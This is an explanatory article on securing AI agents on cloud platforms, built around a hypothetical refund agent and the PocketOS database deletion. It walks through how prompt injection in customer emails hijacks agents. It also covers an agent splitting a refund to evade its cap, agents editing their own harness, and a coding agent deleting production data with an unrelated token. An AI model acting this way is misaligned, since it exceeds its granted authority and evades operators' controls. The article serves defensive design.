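# Security controls for AI agents on cloud platforms, and why "AI seat belts" are hard to build

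## How an AI agent acts and where a cloud platform can intervene

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the agent stops to ask a person. An agent can book a flight or issue a refund itself, while a chatbot only produces text for its user to act on. Many companies run their agents on cloud platforms, which rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest of these platforms, according to *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026).

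Security controls let a company limit what its agent can reach, check what it does and stop it. Most of them, such as permissions, isolated computers and logs, are older than agents. They are harder to apply to agents because an agent picks its own next step, and because companies buy agents so that nobody has to check each step. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose. No common standard, like those for car seat belts, specifies which controls an agent must have.

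*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Definitions of "harness" vary. In that paper it means the instructions and guardrails under which the model works, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the handling of context. For security, it is more useful to define the harness as the software between the model's output and any outside effect, which is close to the definition in Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report. This software gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function outside the model.

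### One refund, from email to payment

In a hypothetical shop, a customer-service agent handles 10,000 tickets a day. Each ticket needs 12 tool calls, or 120,000 a day in total. The agent may issue refunds below $200 without approval, and the average refund is $150. A customer writes that a $150 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The harness combines this email with the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the agent) and any records the agent has already looked up, then passes it all to the model as text. The shop can put a filter here, usually a small trained model that scores incoming text for signs of an attack. The filter has only the email's text, so it cannot determine whether the grinder is broken or what the model will do next. The shop can also restrict which records the agent retrieves, since a record that never enters the context cannot leak from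 it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to limit each database query to what the user could see in the normal application.

The model now proposes a tool call. On early passes it requests the order history, then perhaps the delivery record and the returns policy. Near the end it requests a $150 refund on a given order. The proposal is only text in a fixed format, so nothing has happened yet. The controls at this point are the model's training, the system prompt, and perhaps another classifier that reads the output. The model has more information about the ticket than any later stage will have, but nothing forces it to follow its own judgements about that information.

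The harness turns the proposal into a real request. It holds the history of the session, so it can cap the number of steps or hold a call until a person approves it. However, an agent that can run code or edit files on the same machine may be able to alter its own harness. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that AWS enforces its rules outside the harness for this reason. The machine can be a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. A sandbox can block egress (traffic that leaves the environment) to an unknown server, but it cannot distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one, because both go to the same permitted address.

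The next place to intervene is the gateway, a service between the agent and its tools, where a policy engine allows or refuses each request by applying written rules. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a gateway that inspects calls down to their individual parameters. For the grinder refund, it would check the agent's identity, the name of the tool, the order number and the amount. The $200 rule would allow a refund of $150 but refuse one of $250. The gateway normally doesn't receive the email, so a refund that the customer deserves and one that he talked the model into can arrive as identical requests. A gateway also governs only the traffic that goes through it. If the agent's machine has another route to the payment service, and a password that works there, the agent can bypass the $200 rule.

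The payment service acts last. It can use records that the agent cannot edit to check whether the order exists, what the customer paid, and whether the shop has already refunded it. It has at most a line of text about the reasons for the refund. Once the money has gone, the remaining controls are chiefly the log of what the agent did, which AWS insists the agent must not be able to edit, and whatever means the shop has of getting the money back.

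### Three sources of harm

The simplest cause of a harmful action is a mistake by the model. For example, it may read $15.00 as $150, or treat a question about returns as a request to make one. Anthropic attributes part of the risk to reduced oversight, which gives an agent more room to misread what its user wants. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only display a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, that an agent turns the mistake into an action, such as a transfer of money, which may be irreversible.

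In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads that causes the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. In the refund example, this text is a passage in the customer's email addressed to the model instead of to the shop. The attack works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words as text through the same channel, and it cannot reliably treat the former as instructions and the latter only as information. Rittenhouse and Johnson see the greatest danger where one agent has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The refund agent meets all three conditions because it routinely opens customer records, reads strangers' emails and answers them.

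An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing its task, even when nobody is attacking it and it has the facts right. Liu calls this goal-pursuit drift, in which the agent continues after its operator's intent has changed or after it has reached an explicit approval boundary. Wheatley mentions agents that leaked customer data or deleted databases while finishing a job. In the shop example, suppose the broken item cost $260. The agent isn't allowed to refund that much, so it issues two refunds of $130 and closes the ticket. The customer is satisfied, but the agent has refunded more than its limit allows.

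A cap of $200 per call limits the damage from any single call, whatever its cause, while a filter for injected text does nothing about a misread decimal point. But the cap allows the split refund, because each half is under the limit. A rule that adds up all refunds on an order would catch it. Neither rule would stop an undeserved $150 refund to a persuasive customer.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

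The shop should write "never refund $200 or more" into the system prompt, but it should not rely on that instruction. A language model generates its output from probabilities, and an instruction only shifts them. It can make a $250 refund very unlikely, but other text in the context, possibly from the customer, can make the refund more likely again. AWS's *Agentic security* notes that even without an attacker, the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violating one on the next.

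AWS sells gateways, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic sells the model and has the opposite interest, yet it concedes that even its combined safeguards against prompt injection do not guarantee protection. The argument does not depend on trusting either company. A gateway that compares an amount with 200 never takes the customer's prose as an instruction, so no wording of the email can change the result. Speaking for AWS in an interview in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice compared such a rule to chess, where the game fixes how a piece moves without anyone having to ask the piece to comply.

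The comparison of amounts is a deterministic control, meaning that it always gives the same decision for the same request and state (facts such as the refunds already made on an order). A probabilistic control, usually a trained classifier, estimates whether something is harmful and is sometimes wrong. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) advertises deterministic controls that operate outside the agent's code. AWS's security staff regard such controls as the starting point and classifiers as a complement.

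A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If someone at the shop types 2,000 instead of 200 as the refund limit, the gateway will allow refunds of $1,999 every time. AWS now applies mathematical proof to such rules, but that doesn't solve this problem. The proof shows only that the agent keeps to the rule as the software translated it, and TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* rightly objects that the translation itself may be wrong. Some questions also can't be written as rules on amounts and order numbers, such as whether an email is meant to manipulate the model. For that, the shop needs a classifier and has to accept its errors. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls, it would interrupt about 1,200 of them a day.

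AWS's writers do not quite agree on how long the division will last. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control", but the AWS post on the four principles says that specialised agents might in time replace some of the deterministic limits on other agents, depending on experience and evaluation. That would reintroduce a probabilistic component where AWS has just removed one.

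### Small error rates over many calls

Suppose each call succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A ticket that takes *n* calls then has no faults with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 12, this is 98.8%, which leaves about 119 faulty tickets a day out of 10,000. If each of those led to an undeserved refund of average size, the shop would lose just under $18,000 a day, though most faults would surely be milder.

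At the same 99.9% success rate per call, a longer task of 1,000 calls succeeds 36.8% of the time. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used this calculation in a keynote in December 2026, and ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes him as giving "about a 35% success rate". Garman calculated this figure from an assumed error rate and rounded it down, but the TecnoAndroid headline presented it as a finding that agents are reliable in only 35% of cases.

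The arithmetic also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is unlikely for real agents. A strange ticket that confuses the model at one step will probably confuse it at the next. For the refund agent, an error rate of 0.1% on 120,000 calls means 120 faulty calls a day on average, so there can be at most 120 faulty tickets a day on average. That average would fall to 10 if faults always affected all 12 calls of a ticket together. For the task of 1,000 calls, 99.9% of runs would be clean if all the calls of a run failed together or not at all. Not every fault is fatal, since an agent that receives an error message can try again. But Liu warns that long chains of action amplify small errors. For example, an agent may pick the wrong order at the start and then do everything else correctly on it.

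Garman cited the 35% as a reason to buy Greenlight, the rule-checking service that AWS announced at the same event, but the figure is weaker support for buying it than he suggested. A rule check stops only the faults that break a written rule. It would make some of the shop's 119 tickets harmless, for example by blocking a refund, but the agent or a person would still have to resolve all of them.

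### Who is responsible for what

The cloud provider, the model developer and the customer share responsibility for the refund agent. The split described here comes from the provider's and developer's public statements, not from contracts or law. The cloud provider supplies the isolated machines, the agent's identity and credentials, the gateway and the logs, and must make them work as described. The model developer trains the model. Anthropic says that it teaches Claude to recognise injections and to pause when a request is ambiguous, monitors live traffic for attacks, and has outside testers attack its systems. It asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent.

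The customer therefore has to make most of the decisions. Bice called agent safety a shared responsibility, in which AWS provides the service and customers choose the rules. Neither AWS nor Anthropic can know whether $200 is the right limit for this shop. When the finance team wants a lower limit and the legal team insists on prompt refunds, people have to settle the conflict, though software may help expose it.

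If an attacker uses an injected email to obtain a $150 refund, the shop bears the loss by these accounts, because the gateway applied its rule correctly and the model developer never promised immunity to prompt injection. The shop may also have less monitoring than it expects. AWS states that on Bedrock, its service for running models, neither AWS nor the model's developer accesses customers' prompts and responses. This is good for privacy, but it suggests that a shop using Claude through Bedrock should not count on Anthropic to monitor its traffic and may need to arrange its own monitoring.

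AWS groups its controls under four headings, Scope, Know, Bound and Observe, which Garman presented in the same keynote as "Trust in Depth". ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* compares this to the older security practice of layering defences. HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개*, a Korean summary of a news agency report, defines the headings most clearly: Scope limits access, Know identifies who acted, Bound controls the range of actions, and Observe covers monitoring and audit. For the refund agent, these would be the list of tools it may call, the name under which it calls them, the $200 limit and the log. The categories are one provider's own, and they overlap. ITPro puts AWS's new identity service for agents under Scope, but by the Korean definitions at least half of what the service does, identifying which agent did what, belongs under Know.

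## Deciding what the agent may reach

Before an organization sets up a gateway or a sandbox, it has to decide what its agents should be able to reach. It first lists the agents it runs, including unregistered ones, along with each agent's tools, data and outside contacts. It then grades every action by the damage it could do and whether the organization could undo it, and removes any access the agent's task does not need.

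### Listing the agents and their reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of all agents, including pilots, that records who is responsible for each agent, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Microsoft also put identifying and listing agents first among six basics of governance in a session at a SANS Institute cloud security event.

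Unregistered agents are the hardest to deal with, because low-code tools let someone in the marketing department build an agent without telling the security team. The team may find some of them in the list of credentials the company has issued, since 74% of organisations in a survey cited in SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) already run agents that need their own credentials. But an agent that uses an employee's login does not appear there as an agent. AWS warns about this case specifically, because developers' credentials often carry broad permissions on the assumption that a person will use them with judgement. To find these agents, the company would have to check the software on staff computers and the traffic to model providers, and ask staff.

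Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned "shadow AI" paid $670,000 more per breach on average. The shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, since companies that lose track of their AI probably have other weaknesses too.

The list of tools should name actions rather than services, because access to a ticket system covers both searching tickets and administering the system, which are very different powers. The list also goes out of date. Many agents discover and call tools through an open protocol called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and OpenAI points out that a connector that can only read today may be able to write after an update. The inventory should also include every credential on the agent's machine, whether or not anyone meant the agent to use it.

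### Grading actions and removing the unnecessary ones

OpenAI suggests identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the refund agent, this is more than a single refund of $199.99, because the cap applies to each call and nobody decides anything between calls. If a person checks the refund totals once a day, the agent could pay almost $200 on each of 10,000 tickets before the check, for a total of nearly $2 million, or more if it refunds some orders twice. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce that amount.

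Damage and reversibility need to be assessed separately. A wrong answer about opening hours can't be recalled once sent, but it does little harm. The shop can reverse a change of delivery address only until the parcel leaves. Reading a customer's record changes nothing in the system, but it can still lead to harm, because if the agent then discloses the record, nobody can undo the disclosure.

In May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from itself and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom that emphasizes reversibility. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies as "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), they also recommend agents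 only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the refund agent, which opens customer records and pays out money, so a shop that deploys it accepts more risk than the agencies advise.

Removing unnecessary actions applies least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its current task needs. The refund agent has to find an order, pay a refund and answer the customer. It does not need to delete accounts, export the customer list, see full card numbers or browse the web. The shop loses almost nothing by removing these actions, and if the agent's credentials enforce the shorter list, no error or attack can make the agent perform them. Removing too much is also a mistake. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools, which would leave the shop with more unregistered agents to find.

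Some schemes classify whole agents. The guidance that Rittenhouse and Johnson wrote for SANS and AWS in September 2026 has four stages, from basic chat agents to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. AWS says that each stage inherits every security requirement of the earlier ones. The refund agent therefore needs the controls of a chat agent before the shop considers its payments. Help Net Security notes that prompt injection is a danger even at the simplest stage, where an agent has no tools.

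A separate scheme, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, sorts agents by how freely they act. According to *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), agents in Scope 1 only read and follow fixed paths, those in Scope 2 need a person's approval for every action, and those in Scope 3 act alone once a person has started them. AWS puts systems that start their own work in response to outside events in Scope 4. The refund agent could belong in Scope 3 or Scope 4, depending on whether a customer who emails the shop counts as starting it. Either scope would cover both its payments and its reading of the returns policy, so the shop still has to grade each action separately.

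### Three capabilities that one agent should not combine

Some actions are acceptable alone but dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Rittenhouse and Johnson's warning gave the same rule more than a year later. Willison reasons that an attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct such an agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, because the attacker needs a way to reach the agent, data to steal and a way to get the data out.

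The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to recognise the attack. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of injections. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing such a filter, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, and says the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors cannot do that for users who combine tools from different sources themselves, as MCP encourages them to do. Such routes are also easy to miss, because even a link that the agent shows to a user can carry data out.

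Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the idea from stolen data to other harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wrote, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

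An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Because Meta's version includes the words "change state", it covers a refund from the shop to an attacker, which Willison's version does not cover because the refund leaks no data.

Willison objected to one of the pairs that Meta's rule permits. Posting on Hacker News as simonw, in *New prompt injection papers*, he wrote that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together even without private data. For example, if the refund agent read emails and paid refunds without opening any customer records, a persuasive email could still get it to pay a refund it shouldn't. Meta could answer that the payment service is a sensitive system, so the agent still has all three properties. But then the count depends on what the shop calls sensitive, and the rule is weaker than it looks if designers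 can satisfy it by relabelling a system. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

The SANS and AWS guidance applies the limit to each component of a system. Help Net Security's summary says most of the risk disappears if no component holds all three capabilities, and AWS calls the reduction substantial, but neither gives a measurement. Still, the wording suggests that dividing an agent into parts is a practical option.

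### Two redesigns of the refund agent

The shop could split the agent in two. A reading agent receives the customer's email and fills in a form with an order number, a reason chosen from a fixed list and the amount requested. It has no access to records and cannot contact anyone. An acting agent receives the form, opens the order, pays the refund and sends a standard reply. It never sees the email, so instructions hidden there cannot reach it.

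This works only if the form has no free-text field, because a "notes" field would let the attacker's words reach the acting agent. The acting agent also mustn't read text that customers entered earlier, such as delivery notes. An attacker who takes over the reading agent can still choose what goes into the form, so the acting side has to check that the order belongs to the sender.

The drawback is that the shop loses any information the form cannot express. A customer may explain that the grinder was a gift, that a neighbour took the parcel in, or that only the lid is broken and a new lid would do. Staff would have to handle these tickets. If one in ten tickets did not fit the form and each took five minutes, staff would spend about 83 hours a day on them.

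Alternatively, the shop could keep a single agent that reads the email and the records, but take away its power to act. The agent drafts a reply and proposes a refund, and a person approves both. Customers can explain themselves in their own words, and the agent can take everything they say into account. But reviewing 10,000 tickets a day at one minute each takes about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. People who approve hundreds of drafts in a shift will also stop reading them closely, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways a design that follows its rule can fail.

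The split is the better choice for this shop because most refund requests are alike and staff can concentrate on the rest. Neither design catches a customer who lies about a broken grinder, because a person approving drafts has no more evidence than the agent had.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over 30 hours later.

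The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a string that works like a password) from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, its cloud provider, but the token also allowed its user to delete volumes. The volume held the production data and, according to Crane, the backups.

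The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident register entry, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. However, Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since recovered the database with all its data.

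A list of agents would not have prevented the deletion, since PocketOS knew it was using Cursor. The three-way rule would not have helped either, because nobody attacked the agent and Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes. A list of the credentials the agent could reach might have helped, but only if someone had checked what each one actually allowed. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token allowed.

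Anyone grading the agent's actions would surely have forbidden it to delete production data, but they might still have misjudged how reversible the deletion was. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, while deletions through its API took effect immediately until Railway added the same delay there. A company should therefore grade an action separately for each route an agent can use to perform it.

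Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have stopped this deletion, whatever the agent decided to do, but a narrower token might not have. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single project or environment existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. He doesn't mention an ordinary token that covers only domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, one limited to the production environment might still have let the agent delete the production database.

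Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards in reply to a question. It does suggest that the rules were in the agent's context, but they did not prevent the deletion.

A setup mistake can have the same effect as a forgotten token. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and its database to a coding agent, after an error on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. AWS support helped him restore the data. For the shop, this means the inventory has to cover more than the refund agent, because a coding agent on a developer's laptop could also bypass the $200 rule if it found a payment credential there.

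### The refund agent's actions in four grades

The grades below assume the split design. A refund under $200 is hard to recover, but the shop accepts that risk because each refund is small and a daily cap limits the total.

| Grade | Action | Damage and reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Delete or export customer records | Severe, and a leak is permanent |
| Forbidden | Send a refund anywhere except to the original payment method | Invites fraud, and the money is hard to recover |
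| Forbidden | Change its own limits, permissions or log | Disables the other controls |
| Approval needed | Refund $200 or more, or bring an order's total refunds to $200 or more | Costly and hard to recover |
| Approval needed | Change a delivery address | Reversible only until the parcel leaves |
| Approval needed | Send a reply in free wording | May disclose data, and nobody can recall it |
| Allowed within limits | Refund less than $200, within the totals per order and per day | Small, but hard to recover |
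| Allowed within limits | Open the order records of the customer on the ticket | A disclosure is permanent, but affects one customer |
| Allowed within limits | Send a standard reply to the address on the order | Nobody can recall it, but the wording is fixed |
| Free | Read the returns policy and product pages | None |
| Free | Label a ticket or pass it to a person | Slight and easy to undo |

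## Giving the agent its own identity and limited credentials

The refund limits and the list of forbidden actions only work if the payment service and the order database can use the credential sent with each request to identify the agent and determine what it may do. A company can let the agent use an employee's login, share an account with other software, or act for a particular person under its own identity.

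### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

Coding agents often run on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's login, so the log shows only the engineer's name. The company can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the engineer's, and anyone who hijacks the agent can do everything the engineer can.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes a partial fix for the log. Coding tools usually attach a session number to the programs they start, and a login service can copy that number into the engineer's credentials so that AWS records it. Steele reasons that agents are generally not malicious and do not hide. That assumption is good enough for finding out which agent accidentally deleted a file, but an attacker in control of the agent might remove the session number. The agent also keeps all the engineer's access unless the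 company writes rules that use the session number to restrict it.

A service account is a login for software instead of a person, and several programs may share one. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that companies on AWS often shared accounts this way because they found it hard to give each program a separate identity. The log records the account but not which program used it, and disabling the account stops all of them. A hijacked agent also has the permissions needed by every other program on the account. If the refund agent shared an account with a program that exports sales data for the accountants, it could export customer records too, which the shop has forbidden.

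An agent with its own identity appears in the log under its own name, next to the name of the person it is acting for. The company can disable that one agent, and a hijacker can do only what the agent is allowed to do for that person. These benefits require a credential that carries both names. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* distinguishes such delegation from impersonation, where the agent appears to be the user and the tool may not detect that an agent is involved.

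A separate identity with overly broad permissions is not much better than a shared account. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found a way to steal an agent's temporary credentials from AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. The default permissions were so broad that the credentials gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. AWS had fixed the flaw that allowed the theft by February 2026, but the broad default permissions remained until at least September.

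### From sign-in to refund

Delegated access starts with a person proving who they are, which a customer doesn't do by sending an email. Suppose instead that the shop takes refund requests through its website. The customer signs in, and an identity provider (a service that checks logins) issues a signed token stating who she is. The signature lets any later service detect a change to the token.

Next, the agent has to prove its own identity. On AgentCore, the platform confirms this identity. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that the platform creates an identity for each agent when a company deploys it. The platform first checks the customer's token and rejects a forged or expired one before any of the agent's code runs. It then gives the agent an internal token that links the agent to that customer. According to AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with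 Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this prevents the agent from requesting access in another customer's name.

A token service now exchanges the internal token for a short-lived one that only the payment service will accept. The new token follows RFC 8693, the internet standard for such exchanges, and has one field for the customer and another for the agent acting for her, as WSO2's *Token Exchange for AI Agents* describes. When the agent requests the refund, the payment service checks the token's signature, expiry date and intended recipient. It then checks whether the customer and the agent are both allowed to make this request, and records both names.

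AWS demonstrates the method with an agent that serves sales and finance departments. The agent has no access of its own to the customer database. It can only exchange an employee's token for credentials that last 15 minutes and allow access only to records from the employee's department. If someone in sales gets the agent to request finance records, the database denies the request.

The same demonstration is weaker in two places. AWS's document search cannot enforce the department rule, so the agent's code adds a filter, which a hijacked agent might leave out. AWS suggests separate document stores where a company needs stricter isolation. For Salesforce, an outside sales database, the example configuration sends the user's identity without a token for the agent. Salesforce can therefore apply the employee's permissions but may be unable to identify the agent that called it. Yet AWS's *Amazon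 Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a token that identifies both the user and the agent. A company should check which identities are in the token each tool receives. McGuinness (2026) notes in a draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the agent.

A stolen token can do a lot of damage even if it has a short lifetime. The refund agent makes about 83 calls a minute. At that rate, a thief with a shared account's token could cost the shop almost $250,000 in 15 minutes by paying refunds of just under $200 each, unless the daily cap stopped the payments first. A token that worked only for one customer's orders would limit the loss to what that customer had paid.

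### What the user, the agent and the task allow

An agent should be able to do something only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. In set notation:

*P*(effective) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

Suppose the signed-in customer asks for a refund on her $150 grinder. She can't pay money out of the shop's account, so the shop has to define her permission as the right to claim refunds on her own orders. The agent may issue refunds under $200 on any customer's order. The task, taken from the ticket, covers one refund of up to $150 on the grinder.

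| Requested refund | Customer | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 for her grinder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| $900 for her espresso machine | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| $80 for another customer's kettle | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| $120 for her toaster, bought last month | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Only the task limit stops the toaster refund. Ordinary delegation does not set this limit, because a token that lets the agent use the payment service for this customer covers all her orders. The shop would have to put the order number and amount into the token, or have the payment service look them up in the ticket. The shop should take both values from the order record and the customer's selection on the website, because a hijacked agent that could define its own task would define a larger one.

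Some work has no user to include in the calculation. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* recommends the agent's own credentials for scheduled jobs and for data that belongs to the whole organisation. If the shop kept accepting refund requests by email, its agent would also have to use its own credentials, and the check that the order belongs to the sender would be a weaker substitute for the customer's login.

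### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The attacker needs no permissions because the tool that the program calls checks only the program's permissions.

Suppose the refund agent's credentials let it read every order. A customer gives the number of a stranger's order and asks where the parcel is going. The database receives a valid request from the agent and returns the stranger's address. If the agent used a token delegated by the customer, the database would reject the request because the customer has no right to open that order.

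Delegation helps less when the attacker targets the person the agent is working for. For example, an employee asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward a contract. The token correctly identifies both the employee and the agent, and both are allowed to send email. Limiting the agent to reading email for this task would still prevent the theft.

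The problem grows when an agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its work. If a sub-agent had more rights than its parent, the parent, or an attacker who had hijacked it, could use those rights by asking the sub-agent. Equal rights are also dangerous, because an attacker could gain the parent's full authority by injecting instructions into untrusted text that any sub-agent reads. A sub-agent should therefore receive only the parent's rights that its job needs. If a coordinating agent ran the shop's split design, it would give the reading agent the customer's message and no permissions, and the acting agent the right to make one refund.

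Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* describes a chain at Uber in which one agent calls another, which calls a gateway. Each step exchanges the token for a narrower one and records who is acting for whom. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends the same for companies that use MCP and advises against passing a user's own token down the chain.

AgentCap, the system that Suresh and Gao built, turns this into a formal rule. A token there permits an action *a* on a resource *r*, for a number of calls *b*, until a time *e*, and the holder can pass it on through at most *d* further steps. A child's token, marked with a prime, must satisfy:

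*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

Only the last value has to shrink, so a child may receive everything its parent has except the same power to delegate. The rule also compares each child only with its parent, so a parent with permission for a single refund could give that permission to three children. They could then make three refunds unless the gateway counts their calls together.

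### What AWS, Microsoft and Google offer

AWS's established service, AgentCore Identity, creates identities for agents on AWS's own platform, lets companies register agents that run elsewhere, and stores passwords and tokens in AWS's encrypted vault. Its feature for exchanging a user's token has been generally available in 14 regions since 30 April 2026.

IAM for Agents is newer and still in preview. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's permission system. ITPro reports that IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, from inside-it.ch, contrasts this with using an employee's permissions. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, companies can also distinguish between agents that share one IAM role, in both access rules and logs. Logs don't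 reduce what these agents can reach, so a company still has to write narrower access rules. Signed tokens and certificates both prove an agent's identity. 林 reports that the tokens last at most an hour and the certificates last 12 hours by default.

On 29 November 2026 AWS also released a preview of its IAM Credential Broker, which obtains tokens for outside services such as Salesforce. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the agent receives only short-lived tokens and can use only the permissions of the user it represents. But after the user approves access once, the broker renews the tokens in the background. The agent's access therefore continues after each token expires, so users need to know how to withdraw their approval.

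Microsoft Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. It requires a licence for Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7, and companies can also register agents built on other platforms, including AWS. A template called a blueprint creates the individual identities. Microsoft says an agent identity has no credentials of its own, because the blueprint holds them and obtains tokens for it. Agents also inherit permissions granted to their blueprint. This saves work for a company with fifty similar agents, but one careless grant to the blueprint affects all fifty.

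Compass Security (2026) tested how much power an agent identity can hold and encountered no restrictions on assigning it highly privileged roles in Microsoft's Azure cloud, such as Owner. Microsoft does block certain permissions for its programming interfaces. Permissions can be held in four places across the blueprint and the agent, so an administrator who checks only the agent may miss some of them. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs of Graph, its main interface to company data, do not distinguish agents from other applications and users, so an investigator has to match them against the sign-in logs.

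Unused identities are also a risk, because nobody watches them. Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview policy that administrators have to turn on. The policy warns an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents Agent Identity as a new type of account, distinct from human ones. Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run support it. According to Google Cloud, it differs from a service account in that, by default, programs do not share it, no other account can impersonate it, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. The PocketOS deletion shows why such keys are dangerous. Google renews each agent's certificate within 24 hours and ties the agent's tokens to it, so a thief can't use a stolen token on another machine. This does not stop an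 attacker who hijacks the running agent, because the agent still presents its own valid certificate.

When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show both identities. If a company deletes an agent, the permissions it gave that agent remain as inactive entries until someone removes them. A replacement with the same name and code gets a new identity and starts without those permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent can by default access its own logs, sessions and memories, among other basics, and the company has to grant any other permissions.

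### AgentCap's permission for each call

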